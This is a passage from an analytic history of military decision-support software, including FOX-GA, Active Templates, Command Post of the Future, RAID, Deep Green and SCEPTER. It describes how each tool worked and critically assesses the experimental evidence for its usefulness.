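The objection is much stronger against a game opponent that devises its entire strategy than against CADET, whose plans began with a human concept. An enemy who expects an attack over the ridge gains little from knowing how CADET would time a refuelling stop in the forest. Officers could also edit the plan and, with a tool for non-programmers, change many of the rules in the field. Human staffs are predictable too, because they follow published doctrine that they learn at the same schools. A test of how easily an enemy could guess the plans would therefore have to cover staffs' plans as well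 as CADET's, and neither experiment included one.

### FOX-GA and the missing concept

Another program of the 1990s attempted the part that CADET left to people. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes a plan generator that used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The program represented each COA as a string of 36 ones and zeros encoding ten features, such as which units went down which route, which had priority, and how the commander would use the reserve. About 45 billion of the possible strings were valid COAs.

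FOX-GA started with a random set of strings and paired them off. It cut each pair at a random point and exchanged the pieces, so that one new COA might combine the first parent's routes with the second parent's use of the reserve. It also occasionally changed a digit. It then tested the results in a simple wargame, kept the better ones, and repeated the process, usually for a few hundred generations.

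FOX-GA used a simplified wargame for speed. Units moved between points where routes crossed good defensive ground, for at most 20 turns, and the ratio of strengths determined the losses. FOX-GA tested 3,000 courses of action (COAs) a minute, each against six scripted enemy plans. Hayes and Schlabach estimated that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one COA against one enemy plan, so testing it against all six would take at least an hour. The user saw the best 10 to 20 COAs and kept three to five.

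A COA's score was its average over the six battles. This favours plans that work in many situations, but it can hide a disastrous result in one battle. On an illustrative scale of 0 to 100, a COA that scores 90 against five enemy plans and 0 against the sixth averages 75, which ranks it above one that scores 70 against all six, though many commanders would choose the second.

Genetic algorithms also tend to converge on many copies of one solution. Hayes and Schlabach prevented this by sorting COAs by how they distributed units among the routes. From each pair of parents and their two offspring, FOX-GA kept the best COA and then the best one with a different distribution. They did this to give commanders a real choice, but it also affects how predictable the commander's plan is. An enemy with a copy of the program would learn the 20 leading options without learning which one the commander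 had picked.

FOX-GA found higher-scoring courses of action than two simpler search methods, but the scores came from its own wargame, so this is evidence of efficient search, not of good tactics. The 1998 version also handled only one scenario, in which a mechanised brigade attacked a battalion.

DARPA later connected FOX-GA to CADET in its Command Post of the Future programme. In principle, the two systems together could turn a mission into a detailed matrix, with people choosing among the concepts and correcting the result. Ground and colleagues mention the connection but report no comparison between the resulting plans and a staff's. The blind comparison did not test the combined systems, because every CADET plan in it started from a concept that Army officers had devised.

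FOX-GA's companion program, Weasel, suggested what the enemy might do. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested it on 18 members of the Army and Air Force, who listed possible enemy COAs with and without its help. Two evaluators scored the lists. With Weasel, the scores of the 13 people with less than six years' experience improved significantly, almost to the level of the experts. The five experts' scores did not change significantly, but with so few experts the test could have detected only a large effect.

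Unlike the CADET experiments, the Weasel experiment included a case in which the machine's answer was deliberately incomplete. Weasel left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the routes. Average scores did not fall, but five people who had seen Weasel's list left out the same plans, compared with one person working by hand. Three of the five were experts. An earlier study of flight planning had suggested that people are less easily misled if they try the problem themselves first, but four of the five had written their own lists before they saw Weasel's.

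## Active Templates and Command Post of the Future: tools that leave planning to people

Two DARPA programmes that began around 1998 left nearly all of the planning to people, whereas CADET took a concept from officers and worked out the rest of the plan. Active Templates gave planners in special operations forces, which carry out raids and hostage rescues, electronic forms that did the arithmetic of a plan. Command Post of the Future (CPOF) gave commanders and their staffs maps that they could all see and change at the same time.

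By then, even researchers who built automatic planners doubted that full automation was enough. After a workshop at AAAI's 2000 conference, Gil and Myers (2001) wrote in *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems* that successful systems "require much more than fully automated plan generation". Users generally wanted several plans to choose from, and needed to understand the reasons behind a plan and change it quickly. Many preferred to take part in the planning. Myers had worked on automatic planners at SRI for years, which gives the conclusion some weight, although it rested on experience rather than an experiment.

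Dyer, Cross and colleagues (2005), in *Planning with Templates*, made a similar case for Active Templates, which Dyer had managed. They called full autonomy "a worthy goal" but, like the INSPECT team before them, thought that machines knew too little for it and that people would more readily accept a system they could understand. Because almost all planning was still done by hand, they saw sharing the work between people and machines as a step towards greater autonomy.

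### A plan that recalculates itself

A template is a standard procedure with blanks to fill in. In Active Templates, the blanks worked like spreadsheet cells. A cell could take its value from a person, a live data feed or a program that solved part of the problem, according to *Template Enhancement through Knowledge Acquisition*, a project page from IKCAP, a research group at the University of Southern California.

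Suppose an officer plans a hostage rescue with two helicopters that fly at 200 km/h and spend an hour on the ground. A weather feed then shows fog at the landing zone, and the officer chooses a more distant one.

| Cell | Filled in by | First plan | After the fog report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to landing zone | Map | 300 km | 400 km |
| Flight time | Calculation | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Landing | Officer | 0200 | 0200 |
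| Take-off | Calculation | 0030 | 0000 |
| Departure with hostages | Calculation | 0300 | 0300 |
| Return to base | Calculation | 0430 | 0500 |

The new distance changes the flight time, which in turn changes the take-off and the return. The departure stays the same because it depends only on the landing time. Heracles II, one of the programme's prototypes, likewise updated only the affected information. It also let users make decisions in any order, so an officer could fix the take-off instead and have the program calculate the landing.

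The new take-off time may conflict with other tasks. If one of the helicopters returns from a delivery at 0015, it is now 15 minutes late for the rescue. Comirem, a scheduling tool designed for military air shipping, tracked such resources and identified the conflict. Users could then resolve it themselves, choose from suggested solutions or have the program resolve it. Here they might swap in another helicopter, shorten the delivery or land at 0215.

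Comirem's developers had noticed that people already carrying out a plan cannot easily cope with large changes to it, so they had the program make small local repairs rather than calculate the best new schedule for every aircraft. The repaired schedule may be less efficient, but most crews can keep their existing orders.

### Overruling the template

SRI's earlier planner, SIPE-2, could produce only the plans that its stored rules allowed. PASSAT, SRI's contribution to Active Templates, used similar rules, but only as guidelines. As Myers, Jarvis and colleagues explain in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, a user could break a task down with a template, write different subtasks or drop the task. The user could also hand unfinished tasks to an automatic planner.

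Suppose the rescue template forbids landing within five kilometres of an enemy position, and the database shows a guard post beside the new landing zone. PASSAT flags the conflict and keeps the plan. The officer can tell it to disregard the rule for any of three reasons:

- The officer has newer information, such as a scout's report that the post is empty.
- The rule is too strict for this situation, perhaps because the helicopters will land on the far side of a mountain.
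- The officer wants to see what the plan would look like if the post were not there.

Officers could also give PASSAT general advice, such as that every landing zone should be less than a mile from the hostages. If a new zone was two miles away, PASSAT notified the officer and added the problem to a list of unresolved issues. The officer could look for a closer zone or drop the advice.

A third way to plan was to sketch. The officer entered a few tasks, some broad and some detailed, and PASSAT proposed ways to build them into a complete plan. If the templates didn't allow one, PASSAT identified the problem and suggested repairs.

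In *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*, the project's final report, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) named lack of control as a major obstacle to the adoption of planning technology. PASSAT removed that obstacle, but an officer can overrule a sound rule as easily as a bad one, and the program has no way to distinguish them. An officer who waives a rule to explore an idea may also forget to restore it. Whether overrides improve plans depends on how often officers are right, which would have to be measured in a trial.

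### What special operations planners received

Dyer and colleagues judged Active Templates by how widely it was adopted. Sponsors chose nearly every prototype for further development, and some went into operational use. The best-known product was SOFTools, built around an editor in which special operations planners laid out each unit's tasks on a timeline.

Another tool, Tracker, let ordinary users build their own forms. Dyer and colleagues thought this important because a software company otherwise has to become expert in its customers' work, as TRW had struggled to do with TEMPLAR. Special operations planners are also too small a market to interest large manufacturers. IKCAP contributed Constable, which let users examine and change the rules for checking a plan. The group demonstrated it on a beach infiltration by Navy SEALs.

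The programme also supported automatic planning by funding SHOP2, another planner that worked from stored rules. Developers used SHOP2 or its predecessor to extend an evacuation planning tool.

The adoption of the prototypes is good evidence that planners or their sponsors wanted these tools. It does not show that the plans were better than the same people would have written on paper. Dyer and colleagues gave no figures for time saved or errors avoided.

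### A shared map instead of a command theatre

DARPA's early plans for CPOF involved more ambitious automation than the final system. It first imagined a high-technology theatre in which software agents would help commanders make decisions in front of large or holographic displays. Ward Page, the programme's manager, told the journalist Wilson in about 2000 that a division's decision-making teams had 1,100 people, of whom seven made decisions. He described the others as "basically interface devices" who knew which buttons to press. Page wanted to move as many staff functions as possible into software and thought the group should have three to seven people.

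Senior military advisers rejected the theatre. Page recalled in *Headquarters In a Backpack* (Kenyon, 2002) that they "basically beat us up" and asked for mobile operations without fixed command posts. The developers turned to software for portable computers. By 2002 Page saw no immediate use for agents as advisers, although DARPA had connected CADET to the programme. The Army eventually received a tool for seeing and sharing information that left the planning to people.

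Everything on a CPOF screen was shared data. Suppose an engineer officer in the brigade attacking the bridge learns that the minefield on the forest track is 500 metres farther east than expected. The officer drags the minefield's symbol to the new place, and it moves on every other map that shows it, including the commander's, without anyone sending a message. The commander can also look at the engineers' half-finished plan without interrupting them.

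Page argued that this suited the way officers think. A commander normally looks at a map and describes it over the radio, and the listener turns the words back into a picture. Page estimated that about 70% of battlefield communication consisted of basic information such as where a unit was and what it could see.

### Did commanders make better decisions?

DARPA aimed to double the speed and quality of command decisions, but its published results mostly concern how well commanders understood the battle. According to Kenyon, DARPA's experiments indicated that commanders normally understood about 27% of what was happening. Better displays raised this above 85%, and working together on shared displays raised it to about 92%. The measure covered the forces involved, their strengths and weaknesses, possible developments and the enemy's intentions.

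Kenyon's article doesn't give the scoring method or the number of participants, both of which are necessary to support such precise percentages. Even an accurate score would measure only part of what DARPA wanted to improve, because two commanders who both know that the enemy reserve is moving south may respond differently, and one may make the wrong decision.

*Command Post of the Future* (Emami, 2005), the final report of a contractor that supported many of the programme's exercises, describes week-long sessions in which retired and serving officers used incoming reports to work out what a simulated enemy was doing. Programmers watched, changed the software and tried again, while the officers changed the way they used it. One session in September 2002 mainly showed that the system was slow. In another, the participants preferred a telephone network that the contractor had wired by hand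 to a newly purchased digital one. These sessions helped to produce a usable program, but they were not designed to establish whether it improved decisions and could not do so.

CPOF's manufacturer, General Dynamics (2010), made a stronger claim, citing a DARPA-sponsored study in which CPOF made decision-making and mission planning 400% more effective than the previous system and improved situational awareness by 300%. The 300% figure may be the same result that Page described, since a rise from 27% to between 85% and 92% is slightly more than a tripling. The 400% figure would far exceed DARPA's goal, but it means little without a definition of effectiveness. There is therefore moderately good evidence that CPOF helped officers understand a battle, but poor evidence that it doubled the quality of their decisions.

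### From Baghdad to the whole Army

In autumn 2003 DARPA showed CPOF to Major General Peter Chiarelli, whose 1st Cavalry Division was preparing to go to Iraq. Chiarelli asked to take it with him. In March 2004 the developers began installing 42 systems at the division and brigade headquarters.

The Army had no approved requirement and no budget for such a system, and CPOF could barely exchange data with other military software. In 2004 DARPA and the Army agreed to develop CPOF together for two years, according to a 2010 article in the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal*, co-written by the general who had led the Army's side of the work. DARPA would provide $13.5 million and the Army $37.5 million. The Army would then decide whether to adopt CPOF, which first had to support 200 users, run over standard tactical communications and work with the Army's other command systems.

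Wartime use exposed faults quickly, and support staff in Iraq reported them to the programmers. The first version built this way needed up to 28 megabits per second to support a division at busy times, while the next needed at most 6.5. The Army formally took over the program in April 2006. This was an unusual success, since a Pentagon workshop in 1999 had found that only about a quarter of military research programmes reached development and acquisition. The number of installed systems rose from 47 in June 2004 to 5,794 in July 2009.

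Chiarelli's request is the best evidence that officers accepted CPOF. As with DART in the Gulf War, a commander asked for an unfinished program and used it in an actual operation. CPOF's later growth is weaker evidence, because the Army made it standard equipment and many units had no choice, but soldiers did consistently praise it as easy to learn and use.

According to General Dynamics' *Command Post of the Future*, the company supported the system until 2017. The Army planned to replace it with software that combined several separate systems. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines warfighting functions inside command post* describes this software as showing each user the functions for their job.

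### Teaching the software by example

CPOF left almost everything to its users, which made it flexible but also meant a great deal of clicking. When an aircraft came down, for instance, the staff prepared a "storyboard", a page with a map, the main facts, the likely effects and recommended actions. Building the empty outline alone could take many minutes, while the staff had more urgent things to do.

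SRI and General Dynamics reduced this work with software called LAPDOG, from another DARPA programme, Personalized Assistant that Learns. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues (2012), in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment*, describe how it learned a procedure from a user. For a storyboard, it might work as follows:

1. A soldier builds one storyboard by hand while the software records each action, such as opening a frame or centring the map on the crash site.
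2. LAPDOG replaces particular items with variables. "Centre the map on this crash" becomes "centre the map on whichever event the user has selected".
3. It links the steps, so that the map from one step goes into the frame from another.
4. If the soldier has repeated the same actions for several aircraft, it may infer a loop that does so for any number of them.
5. The next time an aircraft comes down, a user runs the procedure and gets a new outline.

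A simple recording of the soldier's clicks would have centred the map on the old crash. Users could also set a procedure to start automatically at a given time, when certain data changed, or when something changed in a marked area of the map.

The developers had not designed LAPDOG specifically to learn from one example, but users were generally unwilling to provide more. With only one example, LAPDOG had to guess, for instance, whether the number 12 in the soldier's message came from the casualty report or was the same every time. It used rules of thumb, such as preferring recent and direct sources of information. Loops proved harder than the developers expected, partly because many users found the idea of repetition difficult.

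This automation differed in kind from SOCAP's and CADET's. The software learned to lay out a page, track equipment and notify the right people, but not to decide where to attack. Soldiers still supplied the content of the storyboard.

### Fort Irwin and the compromises

The Army tried an early version in an exercise in December 2008, and users overwhelmingly endorsed it. In May 2010 a unit preparing to deploy took a later version to three weeks of training at Fort Irwin, California, where soldiers could use the learned procedures as much or as little as they liked. The Army then surveyed the soldiers and the experienced officers who had observed the exercise, and concluded that the procedures had significantly improved work with CPOF and had in some situations reduced hours of work to minutes, without slowing the system down.

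The exercise is a useful test of acceptance because the setting was realistic and the unit was free to ignore the software. It is a weaker measure of performance because questionnaires record opinions and no similar unit did the same exercise without the procedures. The unit had also spent months helping to develop the procedures, so it was likely to find that they suited its work.

After the Army asked for the software early, the developers had about nine months to prepare it instead of two years. In a large concession, they let only a small group of trainers and support staff teach the software new procedures or modify those in its library. Ordinary users could only run procedures from the library. A badly taught procedure might damage important data or interfere with the system, especially because automatic rules could set off hundreds of procedures at once. Soldiers also changed jobs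 too often for the Army to train them properly.

Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues called this a difficult decision because the technology was meant to let soldiers automate their own work. Units still had more control than before, since they could ask the library builders for a change and get it within days or weeks, rather than the 18 months a normal new version of CPOF took.

From late summer 2010, a team installed the software at bases in Iraq and then Afghanistan. A unit that had just arrived gave the team a standing ovation, while one that was about to go home had little interest in new procedures. The storyboard tool spread by word of mouth because one soldier could use it without anyone else changing their habits. A more powerful tool for managing reports of significant events was much less successful because it helped only if everyone involved switched at once.

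Soldiers with little experience of CPOF often adopted the automation faster than experienced colleagues, because they had no manual method to unlearn. The developers counted this as an advantage, but a soldier who has never built a storyboard by hand may be slower to notice when a procedure has used the wrong report.

### What control cost

Adoption is the strongest argument for leaving planning to people. In *Toward a Living Web of Plans*, Kettler, Hingst and colleagues reviewed several decades of military planning research from Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's laboratory. They found that, apart from automatic resource scheduling, this research had been slow to reach military users despite large investments. Many planning tools required a detailed model of the operation and expected everyone to use the same software, whereas organisations wanted to keep tools that suited their own work.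 CPOF required much less and was eventually installed on thousands of computers.

The comparison is not quite fair to the automatic planners. Sharing a map is easier than planning a campaign, and a war and an enthusiastic general also helped CPOF gain acceptance. Its success shows that officers will accept a tool that leaves them in control, but they may have had other reasons for accepting it too.

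The drawback was that officers also kept most of the work. CPOF could let staff in different places work together with less radio traffic, but someone still had to think of the courses of action, wargame them and fill in the synchronization matrix. CADET, by contrast, had taken over much of the wargaming. CPOF did not produce Page's staff of three to seven either, since each major deployment needed its own support staff and senior trainers to keep the system running.

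Free-form planning also makes later automation harder. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2023), in *SPRITE*, noted that planners still wrote up their plans in PowerPoint, Excel or Word, in forms that other software could not analyse. Drawing on their experience with CPOF, they built a tool for naval planners that turns part of an existing plan into a reusable template. For example, the tool keeps the intervals between events and replaces one carrier group's ships with the corresponding ships of another.

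Nine relative novices each entered four plans copied from written specifications, two with templates and two without. They needed significantly less time and fewer clicks with templates, and every error occurred in a plan made without one. The experiment showed that templates make data entry faster and more accurate, but it did not test whether they help people devise better plans.

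## RAID and Deep Green: predicting the enemy and the outcome of plans

CADET gave the enemy one stored reaction to each American move, and Command Post of the Future left its users to judge what the enemy would do. In autumn 2004 DARPA began Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a programme to predict what a thinking enemy would do next. Alexander Kott, one of CADET's developers, managed RAID, which ran until 2008 and concentrated on urban fights between insurgents and an infantry company with a few armoured vehicles.

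RAID worked during the battle. A commander could ask for a forecast and receive it as lines on a map in about two minutes, and never more than five. In the first year, the forecasts covered the next 30 minutes. RAID also recommended moves for the commander's own troops, because it could not predict the enemy's moves without assuming something about what those troops would do.

### Moves and countermoves

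*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two main parts of RAID. One predicted the enemy's moves, mainly by treating the battle as a game and solving it approximately. The other looked for deception.

RAID used Linguistic Geometry, a method that constructs promising sequences of moves and searches only among those. Trying each move in turn, as a chess program does, would not work. If 18 American and 20 insurgent teams each have five possible moves, there are 5^38, or about 4 × 10^26, combinations for the first step alone.

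Suppose a company must protect a police station in the north of a town and a clinic in the south. It has a platoon in reserve, and an armoured vehicle guards the clinic. The method that Kott and Ownby (2005) set out in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* would then run roughly as follows:

1. **Action.** The program takes one goal and one unit, here the platoon reaching the police station, and constructs the possible routes. The main street takes four minutes and the alleys take six.
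2. **Reaction.** It constructs the enemy's ways of stopping the platoon. An insurgent team can reach a roof above the main street in three minutes but needs seven to reach one above the alleys, so it can ambush only the main street.
3. **Counteraction.** It looks for replies. The armoured vehicle could cover the roof within two minutes, which would make the main street usable again but leave the clinic unguarded.
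4. It groups these linked moves into a cluster, does the same for other goals and units, and searches for the best combination of clusters for each side.

The program would probably recommend the alleys, since saving two minutes is not worth losing the clinic. Unlike CADET, RAID compared several possible enemy reactions.

Game-solving predicts the enemy's best move, but real insurgents may be frightened, reckless or badly led. RAID therefore had a second predictor, which inferred a team's mood and aims from its behaviour. In one wargame it labelled an enemy team on the company's flank as cowardly. The commander pressed on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. His decision was risky, because a team lying in wait can look much like one that is afraid.

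### Guarding against an unlikely feint

Suppose three insurgent teams open fire on the police station. The software estimates a 70% chance that the attack is real and a 30% chance that it is a feint while other teams creep towards the clinic. RAID's developers used "risk-sensitive" estimation, which considers how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely each explanation is. An ordinary estimate would report only the more likely explanation.

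If the platoon goes north and the attack is a feint, the company loses the clinic, at a cost of, say, 10 points. If the platoon waits and the attack is real, the delay costs 3 points. Going north has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The commander should therefore guard against the feint even though the attack is probably real. (RAID's own mathematics was more elaborate.)

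The software could also consider what the enemy would lose and gain from a deception. Another approach compared earlier expectations with new evidence. If intelligence reported six teams near the police station but only three are shooting, the absence of the others needs an explanation. Kott and Ownby recognised that an enemy might exploit pattern-matching software by supplying the patterns it is designed to find.

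### A commander with software and a commander with a staff

DARPA tested RAID in wargames between human players. Five experienced wargamers commanded 20 simulated insurgent teams and could use any tactics they liked. The American commander had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles. Four experienced assistants, two for operations and two for intelligence, advised the commander in half of the games, and RAID replaced them in the other half.

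Each commander played the same scenario both ways, several days apart and in varying order. The players on the insurgent side did not know which kind of opponent they faced, and still could not tell when interviewed afterwards. A weighted score combined progress towards the objective, enemy killed, American losses and harm to civilians. Two series in 2005 produced nine valid pairs of games each.

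| Measure | With RAID | With staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first series | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Average score, second series | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Feints identified, out of nine | 4 | 3 |

RAID had the higher score in 11 of the 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, RAID would do at least this well by luck about a quarter of the time. Ownby and Kott wrote that they had statistically significant evidence that RAID was as effective as the staff and on average more so. But they put the significance at 92.6% for the first series and 81% for the second, both below the 95% that researchers usually require.

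The results are stronger evidence that RAID was no worse than the staff than that it was better. In the first series its average lead was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to 6.8, so a large deficit is unlikely. RAID had replaced four people, but a company commander does not normally have four assistants during a battle. An army that adopted RAID would therefore gain advice it had previously lacked, not save four posts.

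RAID outperformed the staff more clearly at predicting movement. Its average error was about half theirs, and in some games it placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams within one building of their true positions. It also identified demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. But the organisers had told certain players which emotions to act out, so this test measured how well RAID recognised acted emotions.

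These games were easier than a real battle because both sides could see every unit on the map, as in chess, and play stopped every 15 minutes for new forecasts. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The scores are therefore evidence about how good RAID's advice could be, but not about whether commanders would have accepted it if they had been free to refuse.

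### When the enemy could hide

In later games the commander started with accurate information on only about a fifth of the insurgents and had to find the rest from sightings and gunfire. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, explain why they compared RAID with a staff as well as with the truth. An error of 80 metres might be excellent against insurgents who hide well and poor against careless ones. A staff that receives the same reports faces the same difficulty, so the difference between its error and RAID's is a better measure of the software than RAID's error alone.

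The error in each estimate by RAID or the staff was the smallest radius at which circles around all the estimated positions contained half of the insurgents' true positions. The error was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. About 34% of RAID's estimates had an error of 50 metres or less, compared with 10% of the staff's.

This is a considerable advantage, but the measure leaves out the half of the enemy that was hardest to find, which might include the ambush. As Kott and Milks describe it, the measure also has no penalty for false positions. Someone who covered the two-kilometre-square battlefield with 400 guesses, 100 metres apart, would score about 40 metres without knowing where the enemy was. Nothing suggests that RAID did this, but a fair comparison needs the number of guesses that RAID and the staff each made. The staff also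 had to enter its estimates by hand, about every 15 minutes, while the software logged positions for every minute, so some of the staff's error may have come from out-of-date entries.

### What a simulated enemy can show

RAID's wargames were a much harder test than the scripted enemies in FOX-GA because human players could change their minds, set ambushes and sacrifice a team to mislead the commander. Each side also fought dozens of battles, which no army could arrange with real troops.

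The simulator still limited what the players could do, because it decided automatically when teams fired and whom they hit. RAID's developers also used it to study both sides' tactics, so RAID was predicting behaviour in a setting they knew well. In a real city, the walls, the weapons and the fighters' nerves would differ from the model in ways nobody had measured. A real enemy would also have months to study RAID and learn how to fool it, a chance the players controlling the insurgents did not have.

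The setting may have favoured the human staff. The games took place in comfortable conference rooms, and Kott and Milks did not try to reproduce the stress of combat. Tired or frightened staff would probably have done worse, while the software would have performed the same as long as it kept receiving data.

RAID had one trial with real soldiers, at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in August 2007. A company commander used it in a command vehicle during a several-hour exercise, and RAID answered dozens of requests. Kott (2007), in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind*, reported encouraging feedback. The number of requests is a better sign of acceptance than the feedback, since soldiers in a moving vehicle have little reason to keep asking for forecasts they find useless. But a single exercise cannot show how often the forecasts were right. Kott also quoted Waldo Freeman, a retired major general and initially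 sceptical adviser to the programme, who valued RAID chiefly because it helped commanders under pressure to think about the problem. That is a more modest role than telling them what to do.

### LG-RAID

The Army's most immediate plan was to put RAID into its intelligence system, where officers would use it to estimate the enemy's position and intentions. The engineers wanted to split RAID into separate services, one of which would estimate the threat from roadside bombs. This plan used RAID's predictions more than its recommendations, so people would choose the friendly moves.

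The game-solving part of RAID remained in use longer, under the name LG-RAID. Wikipedia's *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, a draft article whose references a reviewer has criticised, reports 18 projects by 2021. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Missile Defense Agency and DARPA paid for the projects, which used the technology for planning, wargaming and estimating the results of operations, as well as for predicting the enemy's actions.

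That so many sponsors returned to the method suggests it worked at least somewhat, but research contracts are weak evidence that it was used in battle. The draft also mentions evaluations that found the interface needed important improvements, and a worry that such tools would tempt commanders to micromanage their subordinates.

### Deep Green and the tree of futures

Deep Green, which DARPA was funding by 2008, applied prediction to a whole plan. Colonel John Surdu managed the program. One contractor, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had a $5.9 million share, according to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008). Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* explains that the program aimed to create options before the operation so that commanders would not have to repair a plan after it had failed.

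AFCEA lists three components: Commander's Associate, Blitzkrieg and Crystal Ball. For the attack on the bridge, they would have worked together as follows:

1. The commander draws an arrow through the forest on a screen and says which battalions will follow it. Commander's Associate turns the drawing and the speech into a plan that a computer can simulate.
2. Blitzkrieg simulates the plan. Wherever events could go more than one way, it follows each possibility, so the result is a branching tree of futures.
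3. Crystal Ball estimates how likely and how desirable each future is, and revises the estimates as reports arrive from the battlefield.
4. It points out which futures are no longer possible and which ones need a new plan.
5. The commander chooses among the options on the screen or sketches another.

Suppose the main uncertainty is what the enemy's reserve company will do. A drone then reports that the company has started its engines. The staff would expect such a report 80% of the time if the company is about to move south, 10% if it is staying put, and 40% if it is about to withdraw. Multiplying the earlier chance of each action by the matching figure, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the new chances.

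| Enemy reserve | Chance before report | Chance after report | Plan's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves south to the forest | 50% | 78% | 40% |
| Stays in the north | 30% | 6% | 90% |
| Withdraws across the bridge | 20% | 16% | 80% |

The plan's overall chance of success falls from 63% to 49%. The battalions are still on the track and nothing has gone wrong yet, but the commander now has a reason to prepare an alternative. These numbers are invented. Deep Green also had to account for far more than one uncertainty. If ten events can each turn out in three ways, there are 59,049 possible futures.

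People kept the formal decisions. They set the goal, supplied the concept and chose among the options, while the software filled in the plan and forecast its results. The software could still have a great deal of influence over those decisions, because a commander can look at only a few of the 59,049 futures and Crystal Ball would pick them. If it wrongly rated a counterattack from the west as negligible, nobody would prepare for one.

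DARPA had also considered using RAID's technology to generate courses of action automatically within Commander's Associate, which would have given part of the commander's creative work to the software. DARPA's later budget documents describe only plans that start from the commander's sketches.

Deep Green's forecasts were harder to check than RAID's. If RAID predicted that a team would be behind the market in 20 minutes, the organisers could check the team's position at that time. A single failure would not show that Deep Green was wrong to give a plan a 49% chance of success. Testing that estimate would require many comparable battles, to see whether plans rated at about 49% succeed about half the time.

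### What DARPA built and what it dropped

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), part of its annual request to Congress, reports that by the end of fiscal year 2009 Deep Green had tools for sketching and speech, fast models to generate futures, and a way to evaluate those futures automatically. DARPA planned to test Deep Green in 2011 against "a live, intelligent enemy", as RAID had been tested from the start.

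DARPA's budget justification of 2011 shows that the main components worked together as a prototype, which military operators had tried in simulated exercises. DARPA had moved the test against a live enemy to fiscal year 2012. The budget justification of 2012 lists virtual field exercises at training sites and a version in which brigade and battalion systems coordinated with each other. Its accomplishments include neither the live field exercises planned for 2011 nor any test against a live enemy.

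The funding shrank over the same period. In the table, amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Date of document | Fiscal year 2010 | Fiscal year 2011 | Fiscal year 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 19.3 | 17.7 | Not listed |
| February 2011 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| February 2012 | Not listed | 5.6 | 0 |

The 2012 document attributes the lower spending to the "completion" of Deep Green and another programme, and says that Deep Green's technologies had passed to the Army. Completion doesn't fully explain the reduction, because a year earlier DARPA had still planned to spend $4.2 million on integrating, testing and handing over the system. The document gives no other reason for the early end.

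Between the last two documents, DARPA cut $12.4 million from the 2011 budget of the project that contained Deep Green, including $8.1 million from Deep Green itself. It did not cut two larger programmes in the same project, one on quantum devices and one on keeping command networks running. DARPA therefore seems to have chosen to give up Deep Green rather than lost it to a general cut. It is unclear whether it did so because the forecasts were poor, the Army was uninterested or other work looked more promising.

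In 2010 and 2011, DARPA said that Deep Green generated "a broad set of possible futures" and predicted the likelihood of each. Its 2012 description omits the forecasting but keeps the sketching. It was also clearer how sketch and speech input would reach users. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* reports a $1.8 million contract to build both into battle command systems. The Army could use such input in any planning tool, whether or not it trusted the forecasts.

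The 2012 document also states that Deep Green "has radically reduced" the time needed to plan and execute operations, whereas earlier editions said it would. It gives no times and no comparison with a human staff, so RAID's wargames are much better evidence of feasibility than anything in Deep Green's budget record.

### SCEPTER and the search for strategies

DARPA returned to the problem with SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency. "Engine" refers to chess engines, which beat human players and also help them analyse their games. SCEPTER is meant to search for strategies for operations with dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of troops. In 2023 its manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense that the programme was still at the stage of finding out whether the idea could work.

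The difficulty is the same one that RAID faced, on a larger scale. A commander's possible next moves have no fixed list, so the search needs some way to leave most of them out. DARPA hired three organisations to try different ways:

- Charles River Analytics combined rules of thumb from experts with machine learning, so that each could improve the other.
- Parallax Advanced Research had military experts draw flowcharts of events and the plausible responses to each. One, by a retired Air Force master sergeant, had almost a thousand events. The software runs through the chart repeatedly and learns which paths lead to good results. Van Parunak, who worked on this method, had earlier developed algorithms that RAID used to predict insurgents' behaviour.
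- BAE Systems trained a simplified model on the results of detailed military simulations. If a full simulation takes an hour, a thousand runs take about six weeks. At one second each, they take 17 minutes.

All three save time by leaving things out, and people have to judge what is safe to omit. If BAE's simplified model ignored mines, for example, the search might recommend the forest track every time, and more computing would only strengthen that recommendation. An expert who draws a flowchart can likewise forget a response that a clever enemy would find. A related problem is that battles rarely repeat and enemies learn from their mistakes, as Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, noted in Live Science's *DARPA is funding AI to help make battlefield decisions*. Software that learns from past battles therefore needs other methods as well.

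Kofford said SCEPTER was "not replacing humans" but giving them a tool. However, if the software finds a strategy that no planner had considered, it has done the creative work that CADET left to officers. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued in the same Live Science article that such systems make predictions while people supply the judgement. That division holds only if people can assess the strategy independently.

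DARPA planned to have military planners judge whether SCEPTER's output was useful. These planners may well spot an absurd plan, but CADET's judges credited that software with foresight it lacked. Paired games against human opponents, like RAID's, would be a stronger test, especially if the commanders were free to reject the software's advice.

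## The US Air Force's DASH experiments since 2025

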